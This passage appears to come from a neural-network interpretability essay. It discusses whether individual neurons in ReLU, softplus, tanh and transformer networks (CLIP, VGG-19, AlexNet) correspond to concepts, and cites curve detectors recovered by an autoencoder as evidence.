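How well individual neurons match concepts seems to depend on the type of network. ReLU acts on each neuron separately and cuts it off at zero, which encourages training to line features up with neurons. The networks with softplus, an activation function similar to ReLU, had separate groups of neurons for the two tasks, but the tanh networks did not. The CLIP activations come mostly from a transformer's residual stream, where no such function acts on each number separately. The low scores of CLIP's raw neurons are therefore weak evidence about the channels of AlexNet or VGG.

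Regrouping the neurons of VGG-19, which uses ReLU, hardly separated content from style. But content and style are much broader categories than a concept such as "bed". A neuron that responds to fur would help to identify both a photograph of a dog and a furry texture, so it would belong to both groups. A network could therefore have an accurate neuron for every concept in Broden even if its neurons could not be divided into content and style groups.

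Curve detectors are the best evidence so far that single neurons can represent concepts. An autoencoder trained without any information about curve detectors found features that closely match the ones researchers had identified by studying neurons. The researchers were right about the neurons they described, but they could not find the curve features that no single neuron represents.
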